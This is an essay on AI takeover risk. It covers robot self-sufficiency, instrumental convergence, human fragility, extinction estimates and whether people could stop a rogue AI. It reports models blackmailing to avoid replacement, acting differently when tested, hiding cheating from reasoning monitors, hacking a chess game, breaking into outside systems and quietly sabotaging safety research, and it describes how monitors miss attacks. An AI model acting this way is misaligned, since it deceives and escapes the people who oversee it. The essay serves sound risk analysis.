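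Profit would push companies to automate, but perhaps not fully. TSMC's pay and benefits average about $136,000 per employee, so replacing all of its staff would save roughly $12 billion a year. Lee asks whether its fabs would also produce much more without people, because if not, the gain might not be large. Cotra thinks the larger gain would come from building more fabs, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC can expand. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable but suspects that the real shortage may be of expertise.

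Lee expects companies in many industries to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor costs less and is easier to repair than one that can walk, and a person only has to bring it parts. Binder considers these remaining tasks a minor obstacle to growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before companies needed more workers.

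But to be self-sufficient, AI systems must be able to do every essential task. A mining company can be very profitable while a few of its tasks still need people, but an AI system that depended on the mine could not keep going without them. Companies might therefore stop automating once the remaining savings were small. Cotra responds that general-purpose robots will learn many physical tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Companies would not then need a separate reason to automate each task.

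Lee also suspects that steel and plastic might never match some abilities of the human body, such as healing. He compares building a robot with those abilities to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra replies that AI far more intelligent than people might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves instead of relying on robots. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would probably find some solution, though perhaps only after decades. If AI systems could sustain themselves with the machines Cotra describes, the number of robots in the world would give little warning of it.

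### How many people does AI need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Nobody appears to have mapped the whole chain of workers involved, and she would like someone to do this and track how the number changes. Her guess is plausible, given how many people work in the electricity industry alone. AI systems would not need all of these workers, because data centres use only a small share of the world's power, but those they did need would depend on many others for food, fuel and equipment.

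If the guess is right, AI systems could not survive most of the disasters that would bring humanity close to extinction. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave about 8.2 million, which would be too few to keep AI running. One that killed 99% would leave 82 million, but many of them would be children, and few would have the right skills and live in the right places.

Cotra thinks the danger would change if AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds of workers, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. An AI system might be able to pay, guard or persuade a few thousand people. This would be harder with tens of millions of workers, as many people as live in a large country, who have families and governments.

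Lee doubts that the number will fall that far before robots can do everything. The work is spread around the world, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. Other workers have to climb telephone poles or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables. He thinks such jobs would require far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens or even hundreds of millions.

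But Lee thinks AI systems could manage without skilled workers a decade or more before robots could replace people. A single AI model might in theory run a whole society in which people wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces. He hopes nobody would put up with this. If people did, an AI system could replace engineers it had lost with almost any able-bodied survivors.

### How quickly could robots multiply?

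Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If production doubled every year, it would take a little over 13 years to grow 10,000-fold, from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million.

Humanoid robot production has already passed its 2025 level. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the estimate for 2025.

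Forecasts for the following years are more cautious. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year. Starting from these figures, production would reach 100 million robots a year at the following dates:

| Starting point | Growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | Doubles every year | 13.3 | – |
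| 54,000 in 2026 | Doubles every year | 10.9 | About 2037 |
| 54,000 in 2026 | Doubles every six months | 5.4 | About 2032 |
| 510,000 in 2030 | Grows 95% a year | 7.9 | About 2038 |

The six-month doubling continues a trend from 2022 to 2025 that Denain and Rivière call anomalous. Doubling production is much easier when it means a few thousand more robots than when it means half a million more. Most buyers have also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots cannot yet do much useful work.

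A shortage of gears could slow production well before it reached 100 million. Humanoids need high-precision reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, but suppliers can expand. If demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots become much more useful, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If production doubled every year from 54,000, it would reach only about 860,000 in 2030, so a gear shortage need not prevent that growth before then.

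Binder uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Today, there is little point in building factories faster than people can staff them. If factories could produce robots to do the work, companies could invest far more of their output in new factories and robots, and output could double roughly every year. The automated part of the economy would start very small, but robot production could still reach tens of millions within a few years. Binder assumes from the start that AI can do all human cognitive work and can therefore operate robots well, so the result does not settle whether Cotra or Lee is right about when that will happen.

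Shipment counts are also a poor measure of how much work the robots do. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, research or producing data, while 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Another count, in TechNode (2026), put industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because the two counts classify robots in shops and shows differently. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, had built 20,000 robots by September. The company described long-term maintenance as an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype or designing for mass production (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

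Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures are some evidence of this. He would also look at cost and repairability, but there is much less public data on how long the robots last. Cotra would watch the share of the chip and power industries that machines had taken over, because specialised machines could do much of the work without humanoids. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, ten times the likely number of humanoids in 2026.

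### When would AI systems need to be independent?

AI systems could take control of the world while still depending on people, by forcing or persuading them to keep working. Cotra considers it plausible that they could hold on to power this way. People would have some leverage, because they could refuse to work or shut the systems down, but conquerors and slave-owners have often relied on the labour of people they controlled. An argument about takeover therefore does not need the Independence premise, although a lasting takeover would require people to keep working or machines to replace them later.

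Cotra notes that an AI system that aims to survive would have to become self-sufficient before it killed the last people, or it would stop running after they died. It might not have to act openly to become self-sufficient. If companies were already replacing workers with robots to save money, the system could behave well and wait.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, includes a sceptic's argument that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can maintain itself without people, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. This is a good reason to doubt that an early attack would cause extinction. The argument is weaker if the system could wait until it could maintain itself, and it gives no reason to doubt that a collapse could kill billions.

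A system that was indifferent to its own survival would have no reason to wait until robots could replace people. It might have a goal that it could achieve without existing afterwards, or it might cause a disaster without any plan. It could start a catastrophe long before robots were ready, but it might stop working before the catastrophe had killed everyone.

Even here, an AI system would have to meet RAND's requirement of being able to operate without people because, as Vermeer noted in Scientific American, completing human extinction would take further action after society had started to collapse. But the system would only have to keep going until the last survivors were dead or certain to die out, which is less than Cotra's definition requires.

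RAND's own climate scenario suggests an exception, because it involves powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI system had people produce enough of them before society collapsed, the Earth could become uninhabitable even if the system shut down the next day.

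## Why would AI systems use this power against people?

An AI system might control enough to kill most people, and be able to run without them, yet never harm anyone. The threshold argument therefore needs the Use premise, and there are three arguments for it. Human extinction might be one of the system's goals. Harming people might be a means to some other goal, because they are rivals or hold resources that the system could use. Or people might die as a side effect of something the system was doing.

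An AI system's reason for killing people would affect how many survived. A system that wanted humans extinct would keep looking for survivors. A system that killed people to remove rivals could stop once the rest were harmless, which might leave many millions alive. If the deaths were a side effect, survival would depend on whether people could live in the conditions the system created.

Extinction as a goal seems the least likely of these. Ryan Greenblatt considers it in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. People feature heavily in training data, so a system might end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks a system that reflected on such preferences would probably replace them with less specific ones. He puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 4%, assuming that misaligned AI systems have already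 taken over.

A person could also give an AI system this goal. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent built on one of OpenAI's models, and told it to destroy humanity. It ran some web searches and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing. A far more capable system with the same instructions would satisfy the Use premise, even though it would be doing what its user wanted.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

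Most arguments that AI systems would harm people as a means to an end rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals (the things they value for their own sake) would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI would have several basic "drives", which he described as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Vold and Harris). Bostrom gave the standard version of the idea in 2012. He argued that achieving certain intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

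Survival is the usual example of a subgoal that helps with many different goals, because a machine told to fetch coffee can't do it if people have switched it off. Even in simple video games, staying alive helps both a program trying to finish the game and one driven only by curiosity, according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists other candidates, nearly all of which are forms of power: resources, information, better reasoning, open options and protection against changes to the agent's own goals.

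Suppose an AI system's only goal were to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would have nothing against people, but they might switch it off, and they use electricity that could power more chips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. If that is right, people can't count on a highly intelligent system to reject such a goal as silly.

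### Attempts to prove it

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn instrumental convergence into a theorem. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over the different rewards it might turn out to care about:

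Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most total reward the agent can get from state s onward, and R(s) is the reward for state s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite when the agent gives weight to rewards in the distant future.

In one example, the agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left where it has fewer ways to move around, or shut down permanently. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states. Going right is the best choice in at least as many shuffles as going left, and entering either room is better than shutting down at least as often as shutting down is better. Roughly, this is because shutdown is only one of the states where the agent could end up. If there were ten such states, a random shuffle would put the highest reward on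 shutdown one time in ten.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem does not support the conclusion people draw from it. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve their goals.
- Agents are likely to pursue power.
- Agents are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

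The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which the first does not establish. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Thorstad has three objections to the theorem itself. First, Turner and colleagues' proof is mostly about avoiding shutdown, and they only conjecture that agents would go on to take resources from others. Second, the problem might have an easy fix. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never leave. The theorem implies that most agents would go there. Third, a clever agent might realise that these states were all much the same and stay away, but that would mean the number of states isn't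 a good guide to what agents would do.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that a real agent acts on the values it has, so the values it would have after a shuffle are little guide to its behaviour. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her is not lucky to have those values, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Developers likewise do not assign values to AI systems at random.

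This last objection seems the most damaging, because the theorem doesn't cover training. But the objection depends on training working fairly well, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds a "wise fool" problem, in which theorists imagine systems clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp why they shouldn't. A defender of the theorems can reply that a system might understand that something was wrong and not care. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but says that anyone who expects AI systems to lack moral motivation has to argue for it.

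Tarsney defends part of the original idea. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and agents with unknown goals tend to prefer more power. But it is often impossible to tell which of two positions has more power without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make its few favourites more likely. An observer who knows only that power is useful therefore could not predict which position a given agent would choose.

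The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in the model would find it tempting, unless the agent could already expect a very good outcome or seeking power had very serious downsides for it. The motive to seek power is therefore strongest for the most capable systems. However, a system that controlled food and electricity would not necessarily have near-absolute power, because it could destroy a great deal, but that would be of little use if it wanted to build something.

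### Would AI systems have such goals?

Instrumental convergence applies most clearly to a system that always chooses whatever action best serves a fixed goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that companies will build many systems like this. An AI system might help a supermarket chain make money by planning and forecasting, as a good manager would, but never think of taking over the world to increase profits, because it had not learned to behave that way. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If systems that pursue goals relentlessly are dangerous to use, customers have a reason to buy other kinds.

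Grace wrote this when the best-known AI systems mostly produced text and pictures on request. Companies have since built agents that work on a task for hours and try other approaches when blocked, which is a step towards the systems that worry her opponents. A system also doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser for the power-seeking results to apply. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended them to other ways of making decisions, including settling for any plan that is good enough. The extended results still depend on counting possible goals, so Thorstad's objection about shuffling applies to them too.

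AI systems' goals might also be close enough to human ones to avoid a catastrophe. People disagree about values, and most would not consider a future shaped by someone else's values catastrophic. Grace compares learning values with learning faces. Programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, so a system that learned human values equally well might make only small mistakes. Incentives could prevent some of the remaining harm, as they do with people who would behave badly if it benefited them.

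Researchers have two main explanations of how the mistakes could be larger. The first is that developers may reward the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. The second is that a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. A program trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these were very simple programs. He tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on a scenario from Stuart Russell, asking whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

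But a model's answers about an imaginary plan are weak evidence of what it would do when pursuing a goal. Grace also allows for a worse case, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on its own. Its good behaviour in training would reveal almost nothing about its real goals, which could be very far from human ones.

### Trade and deterrence

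Even an AI system that wanted more power might do better by trading than by attacking. Suppose a system could either keep a share *s* of the world's resources peacefully or attack, with a probability *p* of winning everything and otherwise losing everything. If twice the resources were worth twice as much to it, it would gain from attacking whenever *p* was greater than *s*. With a 10% share, it would need more than a 10% chance of winning, or more than 20% if the fighting would destroy half of what it won.

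The system would be more cautious if extra resources mattered less to it as it gained more. If the value of resources rose with the square root of their amount, a 10% share would be worth about 32% as much as everything, so the system would need more than a 32% chance of success to justify trying to take everything. A system that could achieve its goal with the resources it already had would gain nothing by trying. Whether AI systems' goals have a natural limit may therefore matter more than whether those goals are close to human goals.

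The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed in 2024 that governments should let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to gain from peace. Tarsney makes the related point that in a world of many competing powers, where seeking dominance is risky, knowing that power is useful does little to help us predict what AI systems would do.

But as AI systems grow stronger, their chance of winning rises, and people have less to offer them. A system that relied on millions of human workers would lose a lot by killing them, but a self-sufficient one would not. Both sides would know this in advance, so people might want to shut the system down while they still could, which would give it a reason to attack early. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the side gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain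 once it is stronger. During colonisation, settlers broke many treaties once they no longer needed local allies.

Deterrence has a similar weakness. A threat to destroy data centres works only if the AI system has something to lose and believes people could carry it out. A system that killed people by accident would not have considered the threat.

### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger argue that people could die as a side effect even if no AI system was trying to gain power. Their human fragility argument has five steps:

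1. People can live only in a narrow range of physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water and complex food, a suitable temperature and air pressure, and surroundings with little poison or radiation.
2. Machines can work in a much wider range of conditions, including under the sea, in space and on Mars.
3. A prepotent AI system would by definition change the whole Earth in a way that people could not stop.
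4. Many such changes, if they continued for long enough, would destroy at least one of the conditions people need.
5. Deploying such a system without any effort to make it safe would therefore probably lead to human extinction.

The fourth step relies on there being many ways for things to go wrong. If people needed ten conditions to survive and each independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). But the conditions would probably not fail independently, because a system that preserved the oxygen for people's sake would presumably preserve the water too.

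The second step is only partly true of today's AI. Chips can work without oxygen, but the factories that make them use huge amounts of clean water, and data centres are harder to cool in a hotter climate. So for a while, AI systems would have their own reasons to avoid some of the changes that would kill people. They would have no reason of this kind to protect crops, and a more advanced industry might no longer need a mild climate.

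To support the final step, Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI system to an arbitrary planet. Nearly all planets would kill an unprotected person within minutes, so they expect most such systems to make Earth uninhabitable for people.

The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the Earth is already habitable and an AI system would have to change it a great deal before everyone died. A prepotent system's changes would be at least as large as humanity's own. People survived those, and the population grew from a few million to more than eight billion during that time. But people made those changes to suit themselves, and many species with different needs died out, usually without anyone intending it. If AI systems reshaped the Earth to suit machines, people could be in the same position as those species.

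Developers also train AI systems largely on human writing, test them, and usually withdraw the ones that cause obvious harm, so the systems people use are not a random selection. A closer comparison would be a planet astronomers picked because it looked habitable from a distance. It would be far more likely than a random planet to support human life, but people would still need to check the air before moving there. Similarly, an AI system might be useful for years while its effects were small, and its dangerous effects might appear only after people had lost the power to stop it.

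Critch and Krueger accept much of this. They say the risk depends on which AI systems people build, and therefore on how much effort people put into safety. They leave open how much effort would be enough, and cite conflicting research. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in complex, tightly connected systems, but other researchers have found organisations that ran dangerous technology for decades without a disaster. So the argument gives a strong reason to think that human survival would require deliberate care, by people or by the AI systems themselves, but no strong reason to think that this care would fail.

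### Would AI systems spare people?

AI systems that had taken over might choose to provide that care because it would require giving up very little. Greenblatt assumes that if the systems had no motive to keep people alive, their industry would eventually kill everyone, for example by boiling the oceans. But protecting people would probably delay the systems' expansion into space by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. They would lose well under a billionth of all the resources they could ever reach there. A system that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss.

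Greenblatt suggests that AI systems might want to keep people alive because they acquired some concern for people in training, or because they expect other powerful beings, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for it. He puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive of this kind at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if the systems were impatient, if many of them were competing in an industrial race, or if they never got round to acting on it.

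His estimates, all of which assume a takeover by misaligned AI, are as follows:

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems that want people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Greenblatt combines these into about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people would die on average, so the expected death toll is around half of everyone alive. He counts forcibly changing someone into a very different person as a death, and he includes any extinction that happens within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the percentages are best read as showing which assumptions matter.

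Others think that people would almost certainly die. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence collecting sunlight could leave people their share and lose almost nothing. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Similarly, the small size of the sacrifice wouldn't protect people if a superintelligence had no desire to spare them.

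Both sides can accept that analogy, because Greenblatt's estimate depends on the systems caring at least a little about people. One reader who commented on the notes put the chance that they would care at no more than 10 to 15%, and the chance that they would acquire this concern in training at only about 1%. The reader argued that developers skilled enough to make a system care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. A system with a distorted version of that concern might prefer simulated people who constantly praised it.

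Training may partly succeed, leaving an AI system with some concern for people. People who clear forests for farmland often set aside reserves for the animals they displace, so an agent can take nearly everything from others and still have some concern for them. But nature reserves exist partly because people had time to notice what they were losing, and many species had died out by then.

The fact that keeping people alive would take few resources matters much less while a takeover is still under way. Killing people might greatly improve the systems' chance of winning, and Greenblatt doubts that anything less than a strong concern for people would outweigh that advantage. The systems might also have practical reasons to kill fewer people, such as keeping human allies. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the systems are less powerful, because they would find it harder to win without mass killing.

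People would not regain control even if AI systems spared them. A system with only slight concern for people might destroy the natural world and keep them alive in a shelter, permanently disempowered.

### How today's models behave

Developers now test whether their models will harm people or deceive them to reach a goal. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In one of its invented scenarios, a model managed a company's email and had a harmless business goal. It read that an executive was about to replace it, and that the same executive was having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario many times to see how often each model would resort to blackmail:

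| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The blackmail stopped when Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, since the models harmed someone to protect themselves or their goal. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave them few other options, and it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models were also reacting to a threat that had just appeared in their inbox, whereas a takeover would require a motive that lasted for months and across many tasks.

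Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. A low rate of bad behaviour may therefore show only that a model recognised the test. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 models coding tasks with opportunities to weaken safeguards, including software that monitored models like them. They found less sabotage after removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions. Awareness of being tested made the models safer in some cases. In others it made them less safe, because they sometimes concluded that they were supposed to show how well they could deceive.

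Other tests have found little or no sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. In a 2026 follow-up to its own tests, Anthropic tested whether models would secretly alter their work on a fictional safety project. Several models intervened without permission but told people what they had done, which gives people a chance to reverse it.

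Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon, a newer and more capable model, were also mixed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to do so. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to get a high score without properly doing the task. This is better evidence of a willingness to cheat than of a wish for power, because the cheating went no further than trying to raise its score.

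Google also found that a model can learn to cheat without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the grading put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Researchers may therefore miss bad intentions even when they read a model's reasoning.

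AI agents sometimes break rules because they cannot complete a task otherwise. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (IT之家, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 test, about 40 Gemini 4 Argon agents with an impossible task and orders never to give up used unauthorised methods against a real organisation's website. These cases support the idea of harm as a means and show that it does not require a plan to rule, but the harm was limited to what the task seemed to require.

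The behaviour closest to undermining human control comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written digest of an OpenAI report, reports that the model completed 40% fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research than as work on AI capabilities. It invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked, and the systems monitoring its reasoning did not notice. In real use, it silently held back about 0.25% of the time. The digest links the gap to ethical doubts that the model did not voice, which is very different from a plan to take over. But a model with such a plan would also have a reason to slow down safety research, and its poor results would look much the same.

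## Could people stop it in time?

Even if AI systems controlled essential services and had a reason to use that control against people, people might still stop them. To do so, people would have to notice the danger, agree on a response, carry it out, and maintain supplies of food, water and power in the meantime.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence in which people detect the problem, understand it, decide how to respond, and intervene. People can sometimes skip a stage, because automatic limits can interrupt a system before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

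### Noticing and agreeing

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece on the US congressman's website. Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. This suggests that Anthropic had missed the incidents at the time.

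OpenAI has since changed its procedures, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it would work less well on a model whose written reasoning did not reveal what the model was doing.

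People also have to agree that an incident is serious enough to act on. In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels. At level 0 there are no signs of trouble, and at level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The 2026 incidents began in tests but reached real companies, so the world is arguably at level 2 already. The scale saves time only if governments decide in advance what they will do at each level.

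RAND has also rehearsed such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response to the president. A key task was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because a government that blamed a foreign rival might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

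### Barriers that fail together

Sienicki and Sienicki list six barriers between a badly designed AI system and an existential catastrophe:

1. Alignment. The system respects the goals and limits its designers intended.
2. Evaluation. Tests reveal what it can do, and people act on the results.
3. Containment. Restrictions on its permissions, tools and network access limit what it can affect.
4. Governance. Companies and governments keep dangerous systems out of use.
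5. Intervention. People interrupt the harm once it has begun.
6. Preservation and recovery. Enough people, knowledge and institutions survive a catastrophe for humanity to keep or regain its future.

The order is only illustrative, and some disasters would bypass a barrier. For example, an AI system that does exactly what its user wants might cause harm because the user told it to. But a single barrier can be enough if it works against the danger in question. A misaligned system with no access to anything important may do little damage.

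The safety that six barriers provide depends less on their number than on whether they share a weakness. Suppose each of the first five had a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail only once in 100,000 cases. But if there were a 2% chance of a flaw that defeated all five, they would fail together about once in 50 cases, or 2,000 times as often, and adding more barriers with the same flaw would not lower that rate.

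Sienicki and Sienicki warn that checks may fail together if they rely on the same model, data, infrastructure or mistaken assumption. For example, a company might use copies of one model to do a job, review the work and watch for sabotage. Every copy could then miss whatever the model tends to overlook. Emergency services have a similar problem if they communicate over the network they are trying to repair.

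Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, which Axios describes, show how much this can matter. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past an AI monitor in ten trials. The monitor caught eight in every trial, 12 in only some and 20 in none, so it caught at least 23% of the attacks in an average trial. If every attack were equally likely to be caught, at that 23% rate, only about three would have escaped all ten trials. Running the same monitor again therefore adds little protection, because it keeps missing the same attacks. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and Anthropic designed the attacks for the test.

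An AI system might also deliberately cause several barriers to fail. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, point out that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. If several barriers failed at once, that might be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than bad luck. The calculation that assumes independent failures would then be badly misleading.

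### The checkpoints argument

Some critics of AI risk argue that so many steps lie between today and a catastrophe that people could intervene at one of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

1. Humanity would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent AI system could threaten it.
2. These include whether to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, or give it access to weapons of mass destruction. Another is whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
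3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions at these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker put this more briefly, saying that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one. In a 2023 article, Blake Richards and colleagues compared a superintelligence's need for people to people's need for plants that produce oxygen. A superintelligence that needed people would have a reason to preserve them, at least until the economy was fully automated.

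The philosophers who reconstructed the argument find the later checkpoints unconvincing. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could acquire resources without permission, prepare for a shutdown, and become so embedded in essential services that people could not easily turn it off.

Some think people would have a better chance of stopping such a system when deciding whether to build it, but they would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. New abilities sometimes surprise developers, and competition encourages companies to play down risks. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading lab paused.

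Defenders of the checkpoints argument have some good replies. A superintelligence can overcome later checkpoints largely because it is, by definition, better than people at almost everything. The threshold argument could involve much weaker systems, which people might catch or switch off. Companies would also probably build many of these weaker systems before a superintelligent one. Failures in these systems could warn people. In 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, so the labs' response in 2023 may be a poor guide to the future.

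Governments can also act without the whole industry's agreement. On 12 June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive led to a shutdown of Anthropic's two most powerful models, according to an article by Lieu. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. The shutdown shows that a government can stop a company that obeys it, but not that it could stop a system whose owner had lost control of it.

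The argument still shows that people could intervene, but not that they would. A checkpoint may also work only if every developer stops there. If each of ten developers independently had a 95% chance of deciding not to build a dangerous system, there would be about a 60% chance that all ten would hold back.

Some checkpoints may also be hard to recognise, because a country could hand its infrastructure to AI through many small, sensible decisions that together leave people unable to take back control.

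### Switching it off

Advanced AI systems run on many computers at once, so unplugging one machine won't shut them down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that narrow interventions, such as disconnecting one chip, cause much less collateral damage than broad ones, such as disconnecting a data centre. Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the problem is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry out that action, and how to check that it worked.

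Colgan and colleagues set out six steps that people could take, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the AI | Nobody is watching closely enough, or the system hides its activity |
| Cut its network access and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
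| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable |
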